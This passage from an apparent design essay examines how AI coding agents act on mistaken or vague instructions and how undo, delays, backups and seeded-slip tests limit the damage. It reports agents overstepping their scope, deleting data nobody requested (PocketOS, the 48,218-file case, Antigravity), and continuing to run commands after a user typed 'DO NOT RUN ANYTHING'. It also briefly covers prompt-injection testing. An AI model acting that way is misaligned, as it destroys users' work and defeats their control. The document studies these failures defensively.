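The last row of the table seems to support leaving out the operator's words entirely only for tasks like these, where nobody had asked for the damage and any unexplained loss was therefore suspicious. In ordinary work people often want files deleted, and a check that ignored their requests would probably block many of those deletions, like Anthropic's actions-only version. Wu and colleagues also acknowledge that restoring a snapshot can't recall a message or reverse a payment.

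### Harmless requests that led to harm

Without such a check, the outcome of a vague request depends on the agent's judgement. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested that judgement on 69 routine tasks, such as deleting stale branches or rolling back a release. They worded each request in 32 ways, varying how clearly it stated the action, how precisely it identified the target, and whether a mistake would affect a shared system. Five combinations of model and agent software ran the tasks with no approval required.

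In runs where the agents acted, they changed the wrong thing or did more than necessary 55.8% to 67.8% of the time, depending on the combination. Across all runs, including those where the agent stopped or asked a question, the range was 27.0% to 46.3%.

How clearly the request described the target mattered most. When agents acted, they hit a wrong target in 9.6% of runs where the request fully identified it and in 75.1% where the description was vaguest. Agents were almost as likely to act when a mistake would have spread (64.0% of runs) as when it would have stayed contained (65.5%). Newer models may do better, but a designer shouldn't assume that an agent will be more cautious when the stakes are high.

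In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code the same tasks with and without a statement of what it was allowed to touch. It overstepped in 0.0% of runs with the statement and 17.1% without it. This comes close to measuring the effect of a lapse, since an operator who forgets to state the limits sends much the same request as the version without the statement.

In one scenario, a casual request to tidy a folder led three of the four agent products tested to delete an old file that held the only copy of the live system's passwords. The fourth product, OpenHands, is designed to ask before continuing. Across the benchmark, it overstepped in 0.2% to 4.5% of runs, depending on the model, compared with 5.4% to 27.7% for the others. Every scenario contained a trap, so these rates are higher than an operator should expect in everyday work. In *SNARE* (2026), agents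 overstepped in 19.51% of 10,000 harmless runs. That rate is also higher than an operator should expect, because the software steered later runs towards the scenarios that caused the most trouble.

Part of Hu, Tang and colleagues' *SABER* (2026) comes closer to testing a precise but wrong instruction. The request is reasonable, but something in the project shows that carrying it out would be unsafe. For example, a user may ask the agent to reset a database, which may be routine during development, but the settings show that this one is live. Across 13 models from early 2026 or before, 82.5% of such runs did harm, not counting runs where the model failed at the task or refused needlessly.

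That figure is probably too high. Wu and colleagues corrected false alarms in the benchmark's scoring and reran most of its tasks. DeepSeek-V3.2 did harm in 52.7% of all runs, compared with about 69% under the original scoring. A newer model, GLM-5.3-Flash, did harm in 19.7%. Agents seem to be getting better at noticing conflicts between a clear request and the circumstances, but they still miss many of them.

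### Agents that ask questions

An agent can resolve a vague request by asking what the operator meant. How often it asks depends on both the model and the software around it. In tests by Ji and colleagues, Claude Code with the Haiku 4.5 model asked a question in 44.5% of runs, while the open-source agent OpenCode with DeepSeek-v4 asked in 1.7%. The model Codex-5.1-mini asked in 31.8% of runs inside OpenAI's Codex but only 10.5% inside OpenCode. The researchers suspect that Codex makes asking easier by giving the model a dedicated way to do it, which would be an easy improvement for other products to copy.

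Agents also tend to ask late. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026), three models each ran 100 sessions on tasks with missing information. GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23%, and Gemini 3 Flash in none. In sessions with questions, the first came on average 43% of the way through GPT-5.2's actions and 50% of the way through Claude Sonnet 4.5's. By then, an agent that has misunderstood the target may already have changed it.

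More questions aren't necessarily better. In *LHAW* (2026), GPT-5.2 asked the most questions and improved its results the most overall, but on two of the benchmarks it gained less per question than any other model. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Design Principles for Human-Agent Interaction*, conclude from earlier studies that people have little patience for interruptions that aren't urgent. Training can help an agent decide more accurately when to ask. The agent trained in *CLEAT* (2026) asked for clarification on 85.6% of vague instructions, and across vague and complete instructions together it correctly decided whether to ask 83.95% of the time.

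Recent models with no such training ask many questions that seem needless. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) tested computer-use agents with simulated users who did not state all their requirements. On information-finding tasks, where most of the omissions occurred, only GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 asked questions in more than 5% of cases (23.0% and 11.8%). Of the 609 questions the models asked in total, 24% were about something the user had left out, 53% were about something the user had already stated, and 23% were about neither.

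The 53% may still have some use in catching slips, because when an agent asks about something the operator has already specified, the operator has a chance to notice a mistake in it. But if an agent did this every time, operators would tend to answer automatically, as they do with "Are you sure?" prompts.

These studies mostly measure whether agents notice missing information, and nothing is missing from "Delete checkout-v2 on the server". An agent needs some other reason to ask, such as a conflict with an earlier message or with the state of the branch. If the engineer had asked to keep checkout-v2, the agent could ask, "You wanted to keep checkout-v2 until Friday. Which branch should be deleted?" If a colleague had changed the branch ten minutes ago, the agent could mention that instead. But if the conversation and the branch both look ordinary, neither the agent nor the classifier has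 a reason to stop the deletion, and the engineer will need a way to get the branch back.

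## Undo, delay and stopping

The engineer who typed checkout-v2 instead of checkout-v1 may realise the error a second after pressing Enter. Confirmations and automatic checks can't help at that point, but a way to undo the deletion can. Undo also doesn't require anyone to predict which instruction will be wrong.

### Why undo can work better than a warning

Jef Raskin also thought that people come to answer confirmation questions by habit, and he proposed a general undo facility instead, according to Salon's 2000 review of his design book *The Humane Interface*. His son Aza Raskin took the argument further in "Never Use a Warning When you Mean Undo", published in *A List Apart*. He argued that when someone closes a document many times a day, closing it and dismissing the warning become a single gesture, so they have no chance to think until the work is gone.

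According to Norman, people detect slips by comparing feedback with their intention, which is another reason to favour undo over confirmation. A confirmation that repeats the instruction gives users little new to compare, but the result of an action can show them much more, such as an unfamiliar name in a list of deleted branches.

In the hospital trial, making clinicians enter a patient's details cut wrong-patient orders by about 40%. Aza Raskin therefore overstates the case against warnings when he argues that even making people type a name before they delete something fails, because they concentrate on the typing. Platt, in *To Confirm is Useless, to Undo Divine*, goes further and would abolish confirmations altogether. Undo is better when it restores everything that matters, but it can't do that for many of an agent's actions.

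Undo also depends on somebody noticing the slip in time, and it is hard to establish how long people take. A diary study can't give the share of slips that people miss, because they write down only the ones they notice. The hospital measure also leaves out unnoticed slips, but it shows that people notice thousands of slips a year within ten minutes. The Citigroup trader noticed a strange figure about ten minutes after the orders began to execute.

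Other slips go unnoticed until someone next needs the affected item, as when a person in Norman's collection found orange juice in her coffee mug. The colleague finishing checkout-v2 may notice that the branch is gone before the engineer does.

### What an agent can take back

Some actions are fully reversible, and others are reversible only for a time. An action is *compensable* if the original state is gone but a further step can produce an acceptable substitute with limited effort or loss. All other actions are irreversible.

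| | Files | Databases | Email | Payments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversible | Edit a document with a saved earlier version | Change an internal note when the old text is on record | Move a message to another folder | Save a draft payment |
| Reversible for a time | Move a file to a recycle bin | Delete a storage volume that the host keeps for 48 hours | Send with a ten-minute delay | Schedule a transfer for tomorrow |
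| Compensable | Delete a report that software can generate again | Cancel a booking, then offer a similar one | Give a colleague the wrong meeting time, then correct it | Charge a customer twice, then refund one charge |
| Irreversible | Overwrite the only copy | Delete a database and all its backups | Send the customer list to a stranger | Pay a fraudster who withdraws the money |

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for restoring something exactly: a complete record of the earlier state exists, whoever made the change can restore that state without anyone else's help, and no outsider has seen the change or acted on it. An audit log that records every old value can meet the first condition without meeting the other two.

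Their own scheme has five classes: no effect, restorable, compensable, hard to recover and irreversible. "Hard to recover" covers cases where the operator needs outside help, such as a support team. They suggest letting an agent take restorable actions and report them afterwards. The agent would need approval or an agreed budget for compensable actions, and approval every time for hard-to-recover ones. It would never take irreversible actions on its own initiative.

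Waghmare and Sufi applied the scheme to 536 tools from 20 MCP servers, programs that offer tools to agents through a common standard. They judged that 333 of the tools changed nothing. Of the other 203, they rated 115 irreversible and 31 restorable.

These ratings are provisional. When Sufi reviewed 148 of them with an AI's help, 75 stayed the same and 67 became stricter. Rating is difficult partly because the same action can be reversible in one setting but not in another. In their browser tests, reopening a closed tab restored unsaved text from a plain text box in Chromium and Firefox, but not in Safari. None of the three restored unsaved text from a rich-text editor. Designers therefore have to test what undoing an action actually restores, because they can infer little from the presence of an undo command.

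### How the mechanisms work

Before a task, the software can save a **snapshot**, a copy of everything the agent can change, and restore it to undo the task. The main danger is erasing good work done in the meantime. In one of Waghmare and Sufi's tests, an agent edited a file and a second writer then changed a different paragraph. Restoring the snapshot erased the second writer's change in all four versions of the test.

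A three-way merge, which compares the snapshot, the agent's version and the current file, removed only the agent's edit. When the agent's edit and a later edit had changed the same line, the merge left the file unchanged for a person to resolve. A similar problem arose in Git, which records the history of a project's files, when a contributor saved a change after the agent's. The usual command for undoing the latest change removed the contributor's change from the branch and kept the agent's.

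**Soft deletion** hides an item for a set period, during which undo makes it visible again. If nobody undoes the deletion in that time, the service deletes the data permanently. Soft deletion can't recover a file that the agent overwrote. It also keeps the data in storage, which is a drawback if the operator wanted to remove a customer's details for privacy.

**Staged changes** accumulate in a list and take effect only when the operator applies them. Abdelwahab explains that customers of Railway, the hosting company PocketOS used, can review this list and discard individual changes. Nothing needs to be restored before the operator applies the list, but staging can't undo the changes afterwards. Operators can also get into the habit of applying every list without reading it, just as they can with other approval buttons.

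**Delayed sending** holds a message in a queue so that the operator can cancel it. Once the message is sent, the best remedy is usually a correction. But one reader of the article in A List Apart objected that a delay would irritate anyone who relied on email for urgent business. The shop could hold a newsletter for ten minutes, but a customer waiting for a login code needs it at once.

**Compensating actions** counteract effects that have already left the system. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) defines rollback as returning to a checkpoint and then carrying out such actions for every effect that has already occurred. The software has to log each outside effect and have a counter-action for it. It can refund a duplicate charge, but the refund won't cancel the overdraft fee the customer paid in the meantime. If the shop's agent refunds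 the wrong buyer, the only counter-action is to ask for the money back, and the buyer may refuse.

**A stop command** should go to the program that runs the agent, not to the model as another message. The program can then block further actions, end the command in progress, cancel anything in the queue and list what has already happened. Summer Yue's messages failed to stop OpenClaw because the program treated them as conversation. Crane cites a similar case in the coding tool Cursor, where a user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING" and the agent acknowledged the message, then ran more commands. Even when a stop command works, it doesn't undo what the agent has already done, and it may leave a job half finished.

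When none of these mechanisms can reverse an action, *Parallax* (2026), a proposed agent safety design, relies on checks beforehand and recommends human approval.

### Three deletions without an easy way back

In three widely reported cases, an agent deleted data that nobody had asked it to delete, and the obvious way to recover the data failed. The agents made these errors, but an operator's slip could have caused the same damage and been just as hard to undo.

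| Case | Time the deletion took | What failed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS, April 2026 | 9 seconds | The customer could not restore recent backups | The host recovered the data about three days later |
| 48,218 project files, September 2026 | 103 seconds | The agent had deleted Git's stored copies too | The project's history was unrecoverable |
| Antigravity, November 2025 | Not reported | The command bypassed the Recycle Bin | Recovery largely failed |

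On Friday 24 April, an agent in Cursor deleted PocketOS's live storage volume with a single request to Railway, its hosting provider. The deletion took nine seconds, which was too fast for any operator to stop it. Crane, the founder of PocketOS, publicly alerted Railway within ten minutes. Railway delayed deletions made through its website by 48 hours, and the alert would have been soon enough if that delay had also covered the API.

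This gap affected at least one customer besides PocketOS. In the support thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a Railway employee explained it to someone whose volume had disappeared on 13 April. Railway announced the fix on 1 May in a product notice, *Undoable deletes* (2026).

Crane says Railway stored the backups in the same volume as the data, so the deletion destroyed both. Abdelwahab says the backups only looked unavailable, and that Railway also keeps disaster copies off-site. The latest backup Crane could restore himself was three months old. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) reports that Railway later recovered the data, apparently in full. Like Alexey Grigorev, Crane got his data back from a copy that he couldn't access himself and hadn't known he could count on.

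The database restored from the old backup was missing PocketOS's newest customers, but the payment company Stripe kept billing them. Crane's staff had to reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and emails while people were arriving to collect their cars. Restoring a database doesn't return other systems to their state at the time of the backup. *Safe to Resume?* (2026), a security study of rollback in agent systems, lists this mismatch with the outside world among five ways rollback can go wrong.

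TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* relies on a Reddit post that the developer has since deleted, so the details rest largely on one person's word. The developer had given Claude Code eleven repair jobs and told it to leave the live files alone. According to Antipov, the first ten went well. The last was the test-environment job with the 614 misleading folder links. The agent deleted about 55,550 files when it should have deleted only about 7,300.

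The agent reported the damage to the developer when it had finished, so slow detection wasn't the problem. Git might normally have restored the files, but the agent had also deleted Git's stored copies. Git could still list thousands of file names but couldn't recover their contents. SC Media UK adds that other developers criticised the lack of a remote backup.

If the agent deleted the files at a steady rate, stopping it after 30 seconds would have saved about 34,000 live files. But few people would watch the eleventh job that closely after ten had gone well.

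Google's coding tool **Antigravity** was meant to clear a project's temporary files. According to the AI Incident Database's *Google Antigravity Reportedly Deleted User's Entire D*, it instead ran a command that deleted everything on the D: drive. The Register's *Google Antigravity vibe-codes user's entire drive out of existence* (2025) reports that the files bypassed the Recycle Bin. Techlomedia's *Google’s Antigravity AI wiped a full drive* explains that this happened because the agent deleted them through a terminal. As with Railway, the protection covered the way people normally deleted things but not the way the agent did.

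Techlomedia adds that the agent then tried to recover the files and probably overwrote some of what remained. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup* describes a later case in which an agent wiped a user's home directory while trying to undo its own error. After a serious loss, the safest response is usually to stop the agent and let a person plan the recovery.

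### Backups and delays that hold

A backup has to be stored where the agent can't change it, even with a key it happens to find. A second copy on the same disk is not enough, nor is a backup that is deleted along with the original. The agent can be allowed to add backups, but only a separate account should be able to delete them. A designer can check this by trying to delete a sample backup with each of the agent's keys.

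More frequent backups reduce the amount of work a slip can destroy. If the last backup was at 2 am and the operator deletes the database at 5 pm, 15 hours of work are at risk. The team also needs to practise restoring backups, or it may discover only in an emergency that the latest usable one is three months old.

Any delay must exceed the time it takes somebody to notice the problem and act. In symbols, undo works only if:

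D > N + R

where D is the delay before a deletion becomes permanent, N is the time until somebody notices, and R is the time they need to find and use the undo command. Suppose an engineer deletes a volume at 5 pm on Friday and nobody misses it until 9 am on Monday. N alone is then 64 hours, and a 48-hour delay has already run out. For data that the company uses only for a monthly report, D should be longer than a month.

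These figures also suggest that reducing N would be cheaper than keeping everything for longer. After each deletion, the software could announce, "Deleted checkout-v2 from the server. Undo until Sunday at 5 pm." It should send this to the people who use the item as well as to the operator, who may believe that everything went to plan. The colleague working on checkout-v2 would recognise the error immediately.

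Like deletion protection, the delay must cover every route to the data, and the agent's key must not have permission to shorten the delay or empty the recycle bin.

### Agents that can rewind their work

*AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that lets an agent go back to an earlier point in its task. Before each decision the model makes, the system saves the conversation and the state of the working folder. If the agent gets stuck, it chooses an earlier point and writes a note about what went wrong. The system then restores the files and the conversation to that point, adds the note, and lets the agent continue.

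The researchers tested it on 82 long engineering tasks. Whenever the agent submitted its work, a program showed it the first unmet requirement. GPT-5.4 completed 62.2% of the tasks when it could only continue from where it was, and 87.8% when it could rewind. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, an existing set of tasks, the gain was smaller, from 78.7% to 83.1%.

In one task, an agent running a smaller model used a wrong setting and overwrote six deliberately damaged image files that it was supposed to preserve. Without rewinding, it could create new damaged files but not recover the originals. Restarting the task restored the originals but discarded the repairs the agent had already made. With AgentRewind, the agent returned to the point before the overwrite, kept its repairs and finished the task.

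Zhuang and colleagues also removed parts of the system to see which ones mattered.

| What the system restored or kept | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Files, conversation and note | 87.8% |
| Files and note, but not the conversation | 65.9% |
| No rewinding at all | 62.2% |
| Files and conversation, but no note | 51.2% |
| Conversation and note, but not the files | 43.9% |

Two of the partial versions did worse than having no rewind, so an incomplete undo button for an agent may be worse than none. If the button restores the conversation but not the altered files, the agent may continue with wrong assumptions about its environment. If it restores everything but leaves no record of the error, the agent may repeat it.

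AgentRewind restores only the working folder, so it can't recall an email or restore a remote database. The agent also has to repeat any work it did after the chosen point. A bigger limitation for slips is that the agent decides when to rewind, and in the tests a program alerted it when something was wrong. If the operator named the wrong folder, the agent would finish the job with no sign that it should rewind. The operator needs their own control for choosing an earlier point, ideally from a list that describes what each step changed.

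Waghmare and Sufi found little sign that knowing which actions are reversible lets an agent ask for approval less often. They applied several approval policies to recorded runs of an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In 1,209 ordinary runs, their policy, which considers reversibility and also guards against data leaks, would have required approval 1,904 times, or about 1.6 times per run. A simple rule based on whether an action reads or writes would have required it 1,895 times, and one based on severity 1,087 times.

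Saving a copy before certain private file changes removed only one request from the ordinary runs. Few actions in the recordings qualified, so this might remove more requests for a coding agent that mostly edits files. The software must confirm that it has saved the copy before the agent acts. In Waghmare and Sufi's tests, the system treated the edit as irreversible and withheld it if the copy was unavailable.

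### Whether undo makes operators careless

Some readers of Aza Raskin's article worried that undo would remove the incentive to be careful. One argued that losing data teaches people caution, and another that users come to depend on never being accountable for it.

The argument that undo makes people careless is fairly weak for slips. The Citigroup trader had good reason to be careful and still clicked through the warnings. Someone who types 1047 instead of 1074 hasn't decided to take a risk, so a harsher penalty is unlikely to improve their typing. But carelessness can affect deliberate choices, such as whether to read a plan or turn off approvals, and an operator who trusts the undo button may well read less.

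Undo could make people more careless, and the extra slips could cancel its benefit. If undo fully repairs a share *r* of slips, and the rest do as much harm as before, slips would have to become 1/(1 − *r*) times as frequent for this to happen. That is ten times as frequent when *r* is 90% and twice as frequent when *r* is 50%. Most people probably wouldn't become ten times as careless, but they might become twice as careless, so an undo that often fails could do more harm than good.

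The calculation leaves out the possibility that habits formed on reversible actions carry over to irreversible ones. An operator who has recovered three wrongly deleted files this month may email a customer list without double-checking, expecting to be able to undo that too. The interface should therefore offer undo only where it has a tested way to reverse the action, and show how long undo will be available. It should also warn the operator before any action that can't be undone.

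## Estimating slip rates and testing a design

A company whose staff name the wrong target every day would notice if undo made them twice as careless, but a company where this happens once a year might never notice. Norman's collection of slips can't show which rate is more typical, because observers record slips selectively. A designer can take an estimated rate from *human reliability analysis*, a branch of safety engineering that gives each task a probability of error and adjusts it for conditions such as time pressure, training and interface quality.

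### Error rates from nuclear work

*Fifty Years of THERP and Human Reliability Analysis* (Boring, 2012) traces the field to Alan Swain, who presented the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP) in 1962. Swain's group spent the 1960s collecting error data, mainly to make the assembly of nuclear weapons more reliable. In 1969 Swain and Jens Rasmussen, who devised the three levels of performance, met to discuss using the method for nuclear power. The final THERP handbook appeared in 1983.

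An analyst breaks a job into tasks, identifies the conditions that affect each one, and calculates a probability of error. Two later methods simplify the calculation. SPAR-H starts with a fixed error rate for an action or a diagnosis and, as Boring and Blackman explain, multiplies it by values for eight factors. HEART, from 1985, defines nine general task types and 38 conditions that make errors more likely.

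The table shows some published rates beside a rough equivalent for agents. The THERP rates are examples from Hanover College's lecture slides, *PSY 330 Human Factors* (2000).

| Error | Method | Errors per 1,000 attempts | Rough equivalent with an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selecting the wrong control from a group of identical, labelled ones | THERP | 3 | Typing in the wrong one of several similar windows |
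| Failing to notice that an item in plain view has the wrong status | THERP | 10 | Not noticing that approvals are off |
| Turning a control the wrong way under stress, when it works against convention | THERP | 500 | Pressing a familiar key that does the opposite in this product |
| Any action under ordinary conditions | SPAR-H | 1 | Sending a short instruction |
| Any diagnosis under ordinary conditions | SPAR-H | 10 | Working out why the agent stopped |

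The adjustments can matter more than the starting rate. In HEART, each condition has a maximum multiplier E, and the analyst judges what proportion A of its full effect applies:

error probability = base rate × [(E₁ − 1) × A₁ + 1] × [(E₂ − 1) × A₂ + 1] × …

Suppose an operator names the wrong target once in 1,000 instructions under good conditions. Distraction can multiply that rate by up to 4, so at half strength it multiplies the rate by 2.5, halfway between 1 (no effect) and 4. Displays that use the same term for different things can multiply the rate by 3. Together these conditions raise it to 7.5 in 1,000.

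SPAR-H's multipliers for actions suggest that designers should put more effort into improving the interface than into training users. Replacing a poor interface with a good one cuts the error rate to a twentieth, compared with a sixth for replacing little training with extensive training.

### How accurate the rates are

These numbers are more precise than the evidence supports. Bell and Williams (2016), in *Consolidation of the HEART Human Reliability Assessment Principles*, screened about 25,000 papers and abstracts and found only 180 papers with usable error data. They left 32 of HEART's 38 conditions unchanged, including some for which they found no new evidence. They are more confident about which conditions matter, and in what order, than about the size of each effect. For example, they put time pressure at about 11 times the normal error rate and boredom at about 1.4 times.

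Bell and Williams also cite validation studies in which HEART's estimates broadly agreed with known data. That is encouraging, although Williams invented HEART.

Different analysts can get different answers for the same task. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission developed a newer method, IDHEAS, partly to reduce this variation. Boring adds that analysts have no agreed standard for how finely to divide a job, and that the number of conditions included in a method ranges from one to 50. Serious accidents are also too rare to provide much data, so analysts often fill the gaps with expert judgement.

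Nuclear plant staff sometimes work on the wrong reactor or the wrong one of several duplicate safety systems, which is similar to a wrong-window slip. NRC's *Issue 102* describes a study of 27 such events from 1981 to 1983, 19 of which involved human error during maintenance or testing. Most did little harm because they were brief or a duplicate system still worked. The count doesn't give an error rate, because that would also require the number of times staff chose correctly.

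A slip rate borrowed for agent interfaces could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. Boring puts ordinary rates for skilled actions between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, but those rates come from people using fixed controls. They are still useful for comparing two designs or finding the assumption that most affects a result. Sandia National Labs' *Handbook of human-reliability analysis with emphasis on nuclear power plant applications* lists helping people recognise equipment that makes errors likely as a second purpose, besides calculating probabilities.

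### From slips to harm

Most slips do no lasting damage, so a designer needs to estimate how many will:

expected harmful slips = instructions × slip rate × share that are destructive × share not caught × share that can reach live systems

"Destructive" here means that the action would do damage that nobody could quickly undo.

Suppose a company's operators send 20,000 instructions a month. All the figures in this example are assumptions. One instruction in 1,000 names the wrong target, 10% of those slips are destructive, operators or software catch 14% of the destructive ones, and 5% can reach a live system. The company can expect:

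20,000 × 0.001 × 0.10 × 0.86 × 0.05 = 0.086 harmful slips a month, or about one a year

The 14% is close to the share of planted commands that Anthropic's paid testers blocked. Those commands weren't the testers' own slips, so the figure is only a placeholder.

| Assumptions | Harmful slips a year |
|---|---|
| As above | 1.03 |
| Catch 50% instead of 14% | 0.60 |
| Halve the share that can reach live systems | 0.52 |
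| Both changes | 0.30 |
| No changes, but a slip rate of 3 in 1,000 | 3.10 |

Halving the reach helps slightly more than raising the catch rate from 14% to 50%. The catch rate would have to rise to 57% to match it, which is high for a confirmation prompt. Moving some sessions to a test-only key may be easier, and the key still provides protection when the operator is tired.

The last row shows how much the calculation depends on the assumed slip rate. Using THERP's rate for choosing the wrong control triples the result, a bigger change than either safeguard makes. The ranking of the two safeguards stays the same because the slip rate multiplies every row equally.

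A company also can't easily check such an estimate by waiting. If harmful slips occur independently at an average of 1.03 a year, 36% of years will have none. After the company halves the reach, 60% will have none. One year without a harmful slip is therefore weak evidence that the change worked.

### When the factors depend on each other

Multiplying the factors is valid only if each one is a share of the slips left over from the previous step. Designers usually have only overall averages, which can differ a lot from those shares.

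Suppose 1,000 of the 20,000 instructions in the example go to live systems, and operators slip four times as often as average on these because many are sent during outages, when operators are distracted. They then make 4 slips a month on live systems and 16 elsewhere. The overall rate is still 1 in 1,000, but the 5% of instructions that go to live systems now account for 20% of the slips. The expected number of harmful slips rises from about one a year to about four. If operators instead take more care on live systems, the expected number falls.

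A designer can avoid this error by estimating the reach among actual slips, or by doing the calculation separately for live and test sessions and adding the results.

Repeated checks are also less effective when their failures are dependent, meaning that one failure makes the next more likely. Under the NRC's guidance on SPAR-H, the probability of two failures is the probability of the first times the probability of the second *given the first*. THERP treats dependence between small steps, such as pressing buttons, as normal, and analysts must justify assuming independence.

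If a reviewer would normally miss 1 error in 100, SPAR-H's formula for moderate dependence on the person who made the error raises the probability of a miss to (1 + 6 × 0.01) ÷ 7, or about 15%. With high dependence, it rises to (1 + 0.01) ÷ 2, or about 50%. SPAR-H rates a second task as completely dependent on the first when the same person does both at nearly the same time and in the same place, so the second always fails if the first did. An operator who answers "Are you sure?" a second after sending an instruction closely fits these conditions.

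The NRC warns against applying the table mechanically. It looks for a psychological reason for the dependence, such as missing feedback or a well-practised response, and notes that new information can break the dependence. The hospital trial is consistent with this, because re-entering a patient's details helped even though the same clinician did it moments before ordering.

Very small estimates often result from ignoring dependence between errors. If an operator slips once in 1,000 times, and a checker and a colleague each miss 1 error in 100, multiplying these rates as if the errors were independent gives one failure in 10 million. The NRC suggests that analysts not put any single human error below 1 in 100,000. It notes that at very low rates they would also have to include events such as fatal heart attacks, since a man in his forties has roughly a one-in-a-million chance of dying from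 one in any given hour.

### Planting slips in a test

A team can replace some of its assumptions with measurements, but waiting for natural slips takes too long. If 50 people each give an agent 20 instructions and slip once per 1,000 instructions on average, the team would expect to see about one slip. In a *seeded-slip test*, the team plants errors and records whether the operator or the software catches them.

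For example, researchers could ask a participant to delete the branch checkout-v1. After the participant types the instruction, the software changes the name to checkout-v2 and shows the altered version in the conversation, the plan and the confirmation. The researchers then see which of these, if any, makes the participant stop. The test should run on copies, or change only the text of a prompt, as Anthropic did with its paid testers.

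The altered instruction only approximates a slip. A participant who remembers typing the right name may notice the change more easily than someone who typed the wrong name and believes it was right, so the test will probably overstate the catch rate somewhat. To see which slips people make by themselves, the team can also run sessions with two similar windows and frequent interruptions, though these are unlikely to produce enough slips to calculate a rate.

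A test should include many different slips, because people may catch some far more often than others. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, where programmers supervised a coding agent, the share who fixed a hidden fault ranged from 8% in one task to 75% in another. Pilot sessions had not revealed the difference. A test with only one of those faults would have made the same programmers look either very poor or quite good at fixing faults. Designers can take the slips from their own list. Some should stay hidden from the people who build the safeguards, as Anthropic arranged when Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested Anthropic's automatic check. Apollo shared one set of attacks so that Anthropic could improve the check, then retested it on another set that Anthropic never saw.

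Participants must not expect the planted slip. Dissanayake and colleagues showed people their results halfway through, and the share of hidden faults they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. One participant said failing a task they thought they had passed made them suspect a trap. Some of the improvement may have been ordinary learning, but either way the later results are a poor guide to normal behaviour. The safest approach is to plant one slip per person, as Anthropic did, among many harmless requests. Participants can know they are in a study without knowing what it measures, and the researchers can explain the deception once everyone has finished.

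Sessions should also be long enough for attention to fade, because a ten-minute test would mostly measure people at their best. According to the NRC's guidance, performance typically drops after about 30 minutes of continuous monitoring, and Anthropic's testers blocked far fewer commands late in a session.

Teams should also test a design with the kind of people who will operate it, such as accountants. Dissanayake and colleagues found that advanced programmers fixed 57% of hidden faults and beginners fixed 17%, while experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

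Dissanayake and colleagues followed 71 tasks with hidden faults through several stages. A designer can adapt these stages, because counting only catches and misses would discard much of the information.

| Stage | Tasks that reached it | Equivalent for a planted slip |
|---|---|---|
| Checked beyond the compulsory test | 65 | Opened the details of the request |
| Checked a relevant risk | 40 | Looked at the target |
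| Produced evidence of the fault | 35 | Had the wrong name on the screen |
| Recognised the fault | 30 | Realised that it was the wrong target |
| Fixed it | 26 | Stopped the action in time |

Participants fixed two more faults in other ways. The biggest drop-off came after the first stage, when people checked something irrelevant, such as rerunning an example that already worked. If a seeded-slip test shows the same pattern, the designer should make the target more prominent. If people look at the wrong name and still approve it, the name may be too similar to the right one.

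The time people spend is also worth recording. Programmers who fixed the fault took 10.8 minutes on average, compared with 5.8 for those who didn't, and spent a larger share of that time without typing. Eye movements, heart rate and how confident people felt did not reliably indicate whether they had fixed the fault.

Finally, the test needs correct instructions as well as planted slips, to show how often the design stops people needlessly.

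### How many people to test

Small tests can miss serious problems. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives an upper limit for p of about 3/n. A design that passes 50 trials without a failure could still fail 6% of the time. Showing that it fails less than once in 1,000 trials would take about 3,000 trials without a failure.

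The trials also have to be independent. Trajectory Labs tested 72 prompt injections for Anthropic, running each one 10 times. Prompt injections are hidden instructions that try to hijack an agent. None succeeded against the three Claude models tested in auto mode. If the 720 attempts on a model were independent, the upper limit on the attack success rate would be about 0.4%. If repeating an attack revealed nothing new, only the 72 different attacks would count, and the limit would be about 4%. Similarly, ten planted slips shown to one participant may not count as ten independent trials.

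Comparing two designs takes more people than designers may expect. For a standard test with a 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, the number needed in each group is roughly:

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

| Difference to detect | Needed in each group |
|---|---|
| Miss rate of 86% or 50% | About 23 people |
| Miss rate of 20% or 10% | About 200 people |
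| Slip rate of 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 2,000 | About 47,000 instructions |

If each person sees one planted slip, a test needs about 400 people in total to distinguish a 20% miss rate from a 10% one. A small team can't usually recruit that many, but it can look for large improvements with about 50. It can also run planted slips through an automatic check thousands of times, since software, unlike people, doesn't become suspicious. The test in the last row would take the company in the example nearly five months, even if it could recognise every slip.

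### Harm in flagged sessions

Data from real use avoid the artificiality of a test but have other problems. For example, Anthropic's comparison of flagged Claude Code sessions included only accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. In the comparison, serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. "Serious" meant 7 or more on a scale from 0 to 10, where 7 meant something like deleting rows from a live database. The gap held at every level of severity that Anthropic tested.

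These are shares of flagged sessions, so they depend on what the safety systems flag. Suppose, for illustration, that each mode had 100,000 sessions, and the systems flagged 1,000 manual ones and 3,000 automatic ones. The percentages would then give 63 harmful manual sessions and 72 harmful automatic ones, which reverses the ranking. Anthropic doesn't say how many sessions it examined or what share of each mode the systems flagged.

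Users also chose their own mode, so riskier work may have stayed under manual approval. But sessions in auto mode may have run longer, with more opportunities for harm, in which case the comparison understates auto mode's advantage. The data can't show which effect was larger.

The headline figures exclude harm that the user explicitly requested, so they also exclude slips in which the user worded a mistaken request precisely. Stopping these slips would therefore not improve a mode's score.

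The comparison is reasonable evidence that auto mode doesn't make overreach dramatically worse, and auto mode may well reduce it. A stronger study would assign the starting mode at random, grade a random sample of all sessions, report requested harm separately, and ask the operator a follow-up question soon afterwards. Claude Code's default changed gradually, so Anthropic also had an easier option. It could have compared the change in harm on plans that switched in August with the change over the same weeks on plans that switched later.

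### Signals from ordinary use

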